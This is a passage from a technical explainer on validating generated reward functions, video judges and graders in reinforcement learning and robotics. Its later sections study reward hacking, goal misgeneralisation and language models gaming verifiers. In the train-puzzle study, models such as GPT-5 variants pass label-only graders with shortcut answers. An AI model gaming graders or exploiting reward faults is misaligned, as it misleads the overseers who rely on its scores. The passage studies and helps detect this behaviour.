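Feedback on individual components was not among the four, despite the large benefit Ma and colleagues had measured. The tasks were different, and the generator was Claude Opus 5, a much newer model that may need less help to find a fault.

Revision also mattered less than Eureka's results suggest. With a budget of 16 reward functions, writing them all at once worked about as well on seven of ten tasks as revising over several rounds. Revision helped on the other three, which the system had not already solved.

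### The metric has to be right

Developers who choose reward functions by their results need to validate the task metric instead of the reward function. They no longer have to judge whether the code makes sense, but any error in the metric can determine which function they choose.

*A Bird's-Eye View* includes a task in which a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One trained policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences, which was enough to reject it but was not included in the score.

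Wan and colleagues found that robot benchmarks report policies' success rates far more often than the error rates of the checks that determine success. Their survey also distinguishes generated checks by whether anyone compares them with the task. In ReKep, where nobody makes this comparison, a model expresses a task as constraints on points of an object and a solver turns the constraints into movements.

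| System | What the model writes | How developers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward functions | Task metric, applied to trained policies |
| Text2Reward | Reward functions | People's comments on the robot's behaviour |
| Code-as-Monitor | Code that watches a robot at work | A test that the code runs |
| ReKep | Constraints on the robot's movement | No test against the task |

Reward functions are easier to test through a trained policy than monitors or constraints are, because developers have to train policies on them anyway. A monitor or constraint produces no trained policy to measure, so developers could instead run it on recorded successes and failures, as they test a grader on right and wrong answers.

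### Judges for tasks without a metric

When a task has no usable metric, often because the person wants a certain style of movement, people can judge the policy by watching it. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a person described what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and the generator revised the reward in response. Twenty other people then compared videos of the resulting policy and Eureka's original policy, without knowing which was which. A large majority preferred the revised policy, which had a safer and more stable gait but ran slightly slower, so selection by speed alone would have chosen the original.

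#### How well people agree with a metric

*A Bird's-Eye View* measured how reliable such judgments are. Two of its authors rated 257 clips for how fully the robot completed its task, without knowing which system had produced each clip. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
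| Robot arm moving objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated robots | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Robot assisting a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. In the patient tasks, people's ratings were too high because the videos often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient. In the humanoid tasks, the benchmark scores were too high because they rewarded upright forward movement that the raters did not consider walking. Low agreement between a judge and a metric therefore does not establish which of them is wrong.

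The two raters ranked the clips they shared similarly (correlation 0.83), but gave identical ratings only 42% of the time. They agreed less about whether the movement looked natural (0.54). With two raters and about twenty shared clips, these figures are only rough estimates.

#### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can evaluate far more attempts than a person can. In the comparison of reward-design systems, the model received 20 evenly spaced images from each attempt. In a 1,000-step episode, that is one image every 50 steps, so the model can miss a brief collision. It also cannot detect force or directly measure speed. *A Bird's-Eye View* recommends giving the model such quantities when the task depends on them.

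On average, people's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23, whether the policy was good or bad. The vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, did about as well as people on poor policies and slightly better on middling ones, but its average error on the best policies was about 0.42. An error that large can easily put two good policies in the wrong order, unless the model underrates all good policies by the same amount.

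The video judge, a vision-language model, was still useful for searching. Two versions of a new system differed only in how they ranked candidates. One used the benchmark's own signal and the other used the judge. The first came top overall, but the version with the judge still beat Eureka and three other systems that had access to the benchmark's scores.

Agreement with people also depends on what the judge is shown. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which the same judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and model-generated video. They also cite a case in which advanced models judged a failed attempt to open a drawer successful.

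If the judge also supplies the training reward, the policy may learn to exploit its errors. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy at the start and end of training with both the training judge and a panel of judges that played no part in training. The share of the improvement that the panel confirms is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training judge}}}.$$

If the training judge's score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the panel's rises from 0.4 to 0.5, only a quarter of the gain appears in the panel's score. No robotics study was found that had measured how far a policy can be trained against a learned judge before the judge's scores stop tracking task performance.

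#### Tests on real robots

Tests on real hardware show whether a policy relies on simulator errors, but each trial takes time, and a person or a program still has to judge the result. In RoboArena, people compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. AutoEval runs unattended and uses a trained classifier to recognise success.

Small numbers of trials leave considerable uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. The SureSim method reduces this uncertainty by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. It measures the average difference between simulation and reality on the real trials, then corrects the simulated estimate by that amount. Wan and colleagues note that the correction may no longer hold after further training changes the policy.

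### A bad policy does not prove a bad reward

If the policy fails on a correct metric, the reward may still be sound, as DoorKey's built-in reward is. The cause may be too little training, poor exploration or, on tasks such as Hopper, an unlucky training run.

The choice of learning algorithm matters too. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They used Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world in which Muslimani and colleagues later tested their coefficient. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

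They define overfitting much as it is defined for predictions from data. Let $M(r,d)$ be the task score from training on reward $r$ with setup $d$, which includes the algorithm and its settings. Reward $r_1$ is overfitted to the setups $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ does worse on them but better across the wider range $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d\in D_1}[M(r_1,d)] > \mathbb{E}_{d\in D_1}[M(r_2,d)], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{d\in D}[M(r_1,d)] < \mathbb{E}_{d\in D}[M(r_2,d)].$$

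Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' task scores. They then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. The correlations between the rankings (Kendall's tau-b) ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two rankings put a pair of reward functions in the same order 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

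One reward function kept the agent fed for an average of about 47 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with 0.99. Another averaged 46 steps with the algorithm DDQN and almost zero with A2C in the first ten runs of each. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 with DDQN and 3 with A2C. The gap probably shrank because the researchers had picked this function for its extreme difference in the first runs.

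These scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast the agents learned. Rankings based only on the final policies might agree more closely. Many of the 5,196 functions also described the task poorly, and changing the discount factor can change which policy is best.

The researchers then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design rewards for the task. They examined 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. With one participant's discarded function, a DDQN agent stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with about 0.2 with the submitted function.

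Eureka's search uses one algorithm and one group of settings per task. A developer who wants to reuse the winning reward elsewhere should therefore retrain policies on several of the best candidate rewards, using at least one other algorithm.

### A good policy does not prove a good reward

A faulty reward can produce a good policy if the fault does not matter under the test conditions. Booth and colleagues found many such rewards in the same study. They calculated near-optimal policies directly, so these results do not depend on whether a learning algorithm succeeded. Of the 30 participants' rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners with a short path between them, but only 14 did when the food and water were as far apart as possible.

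One participant's reward gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when only one of these was true, and −0.05 when both were. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. A rough calculation of the average reward per step, ignoring discounting, shows why the distance matters:

| Behaviour | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
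|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water and keep drinking | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Walk to the food, eat until thirsty, return to drink | 0.62 | 0.38 |

If the food is near, the agent gets more reward by eating, so the fault doesn't show. If the food is far away, the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and going hungry. The reward function would therefore pass a test that used only the layout with nearby food.

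The faulty DoorKey function could pass a test for a similar reason. With an episode limit of 40 steps instead of 640, and rewards discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$, pushing against a wall throughout gives a return of 0.66. Opening the door and then pushing against a wall gives about 0.88, while the 30-step solution gives 0.93. An agent that learned to maximise this reward would reach the goal, and its success rate would look perfect. With the 640-step limit, the agent would learn from the same code to push against the wall.

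A strong learning algorithm can also hide differences between rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View* used a modest algorithm for its robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solved several of them with almost any reasonable reward.

#### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" had led to the same behaviour, so the training results could not distinguish them.

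*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but the two need different repairs. CoinRun's reward gives nothing for running past the coin, so rewriting the reward would not help. The agent needs training levels with the coin in different places. In the Hungry-Thirsty example, the reward favours staying at the water, so more varied training would teach that behaviour more thoroughly. Comparing the returns of the bad and intended behaviours in the new conditions shows which repair is needed, as it does after a failed probe run.

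### Faults that appear with stronger policies

Some faults stay hidden until the policy is capable enough to exploit them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on these rewards and scored the resulting policies with the true reward.

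With five of the nine faulty rewards, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward but less of the true one. In four of these cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

One of the sudden changes involved a self-driving car joining a motorway. The true reward included short journey times, but the faulty one rewarded high average speed instead. The car merged when its policy used a small network, slowing the other traffic slightly, but stopped on the slip road when the network was larger. Suppose ten cars, including this one, would all travel at 25 metres per second if it merged. If it stops and the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27, although the stopped car never arrives. A tester could not have predicted this change from the smaller policies' results.

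The other four rewards caused no such decline. In the Atari game, one reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they generally did well on both rewards.

A successful test therefore applies only to policies about as capable as the one tested. A developer who validates a reward with a small network should repeat the behavioural checks after training a much larger one, or after training for longer. In another Atari experiment, the true reward rose with the faulty one at first but fell later.

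### Renaming the parts of a problem

For language models, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, devised a test that reveals one kind of false success. They used logic puzzles about trains. The model receives facts about each train and a label for its direction, and has to find a rule that explains the labels. For example, suppose `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car":

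```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

A model can also answer `eastbound(train0)`, which gives every train the right label without stating a rule. A grader that checks only the labels accepts both answers.

The test renames the trains and cars but leaves everything else unchanged, so `train0` might become `t1`. The program then grades the same answer on the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that names `train0` fails because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a *shortcut* if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, and it also catches lists disguised as rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions were the names of individual cars.

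The results below come from 1,000 puzzles per model. Only answers that survive renaming count as correct.

| Model | Correct on the hardest quarter | Shortcuts on all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |

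The models that had not been trained with automatic graders, as far as the researchers could tell, took no shortcuts. OLMo-3 had been trained with such graders and took none either, so this training does not always lead to shortcuts.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with the ordinary grader and one with a grader that renamed the trains. With the ordinary grader, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250, so a test at step 200 would have missed the problem. After that, the original score kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10.

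With the renaming grader, the gap stayed near zero, as expected, since answers that failed after renaming earned no reward. Training can therefore remove this kind of shortcut, but other kinds may remain. For example, a model could describe every eastbound train in full without using its name. That list would still pass after renaming but would probably fail on new trains, so a tester should try new trains as well.

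#### Whether stronger models exploit more faults

Newer evidence on Pan and colleagues' finding is mixed. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that exploitation becomes more serious as models become more capable. In the train puzzles, more reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts. But the full GPT-5 solved more puzzles than any version of the smaller models and took only four shortcuts, while the weakest model in the family took the most. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on shortcuts when a puzzle is too hard for them. A stronger model may be better at finding a fault in the grader but have less need to exploit it.

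The models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Rajan's more recent audit of coding tests found that a stronger model exploited many more gaps when asked to, which shows greater ability to exploit them but not greater inclination.

#### Surface changes for control tasks

Robot researchers use similar tests. Wan and colleagues describe The Colosseum, a benchmark that keeps the task and the success check fixed while changing the colours, lighting and background. If the policy fails after such a change, it was relying on something irrelevant to the task.

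The same idea can test a reward function if the developer trains a new policy after making the change. One of the generated DoorKey rewards in the previous section gave the agent a bonus for getting further to the right than before, which helps because DoorKey always puts the goal on the right. In a mirrored room, where the agent starts on the right and the goal is on the left, the task is equally hard but the bonus no longer leads the agent towards the door. A policy trained in ordinary rooms might fail there because it was never trained in a mirrored one. If policies trained from scratch in mirrored rooms also do much worse than those trained in ordinary rooms, the reward function depends on the layout.
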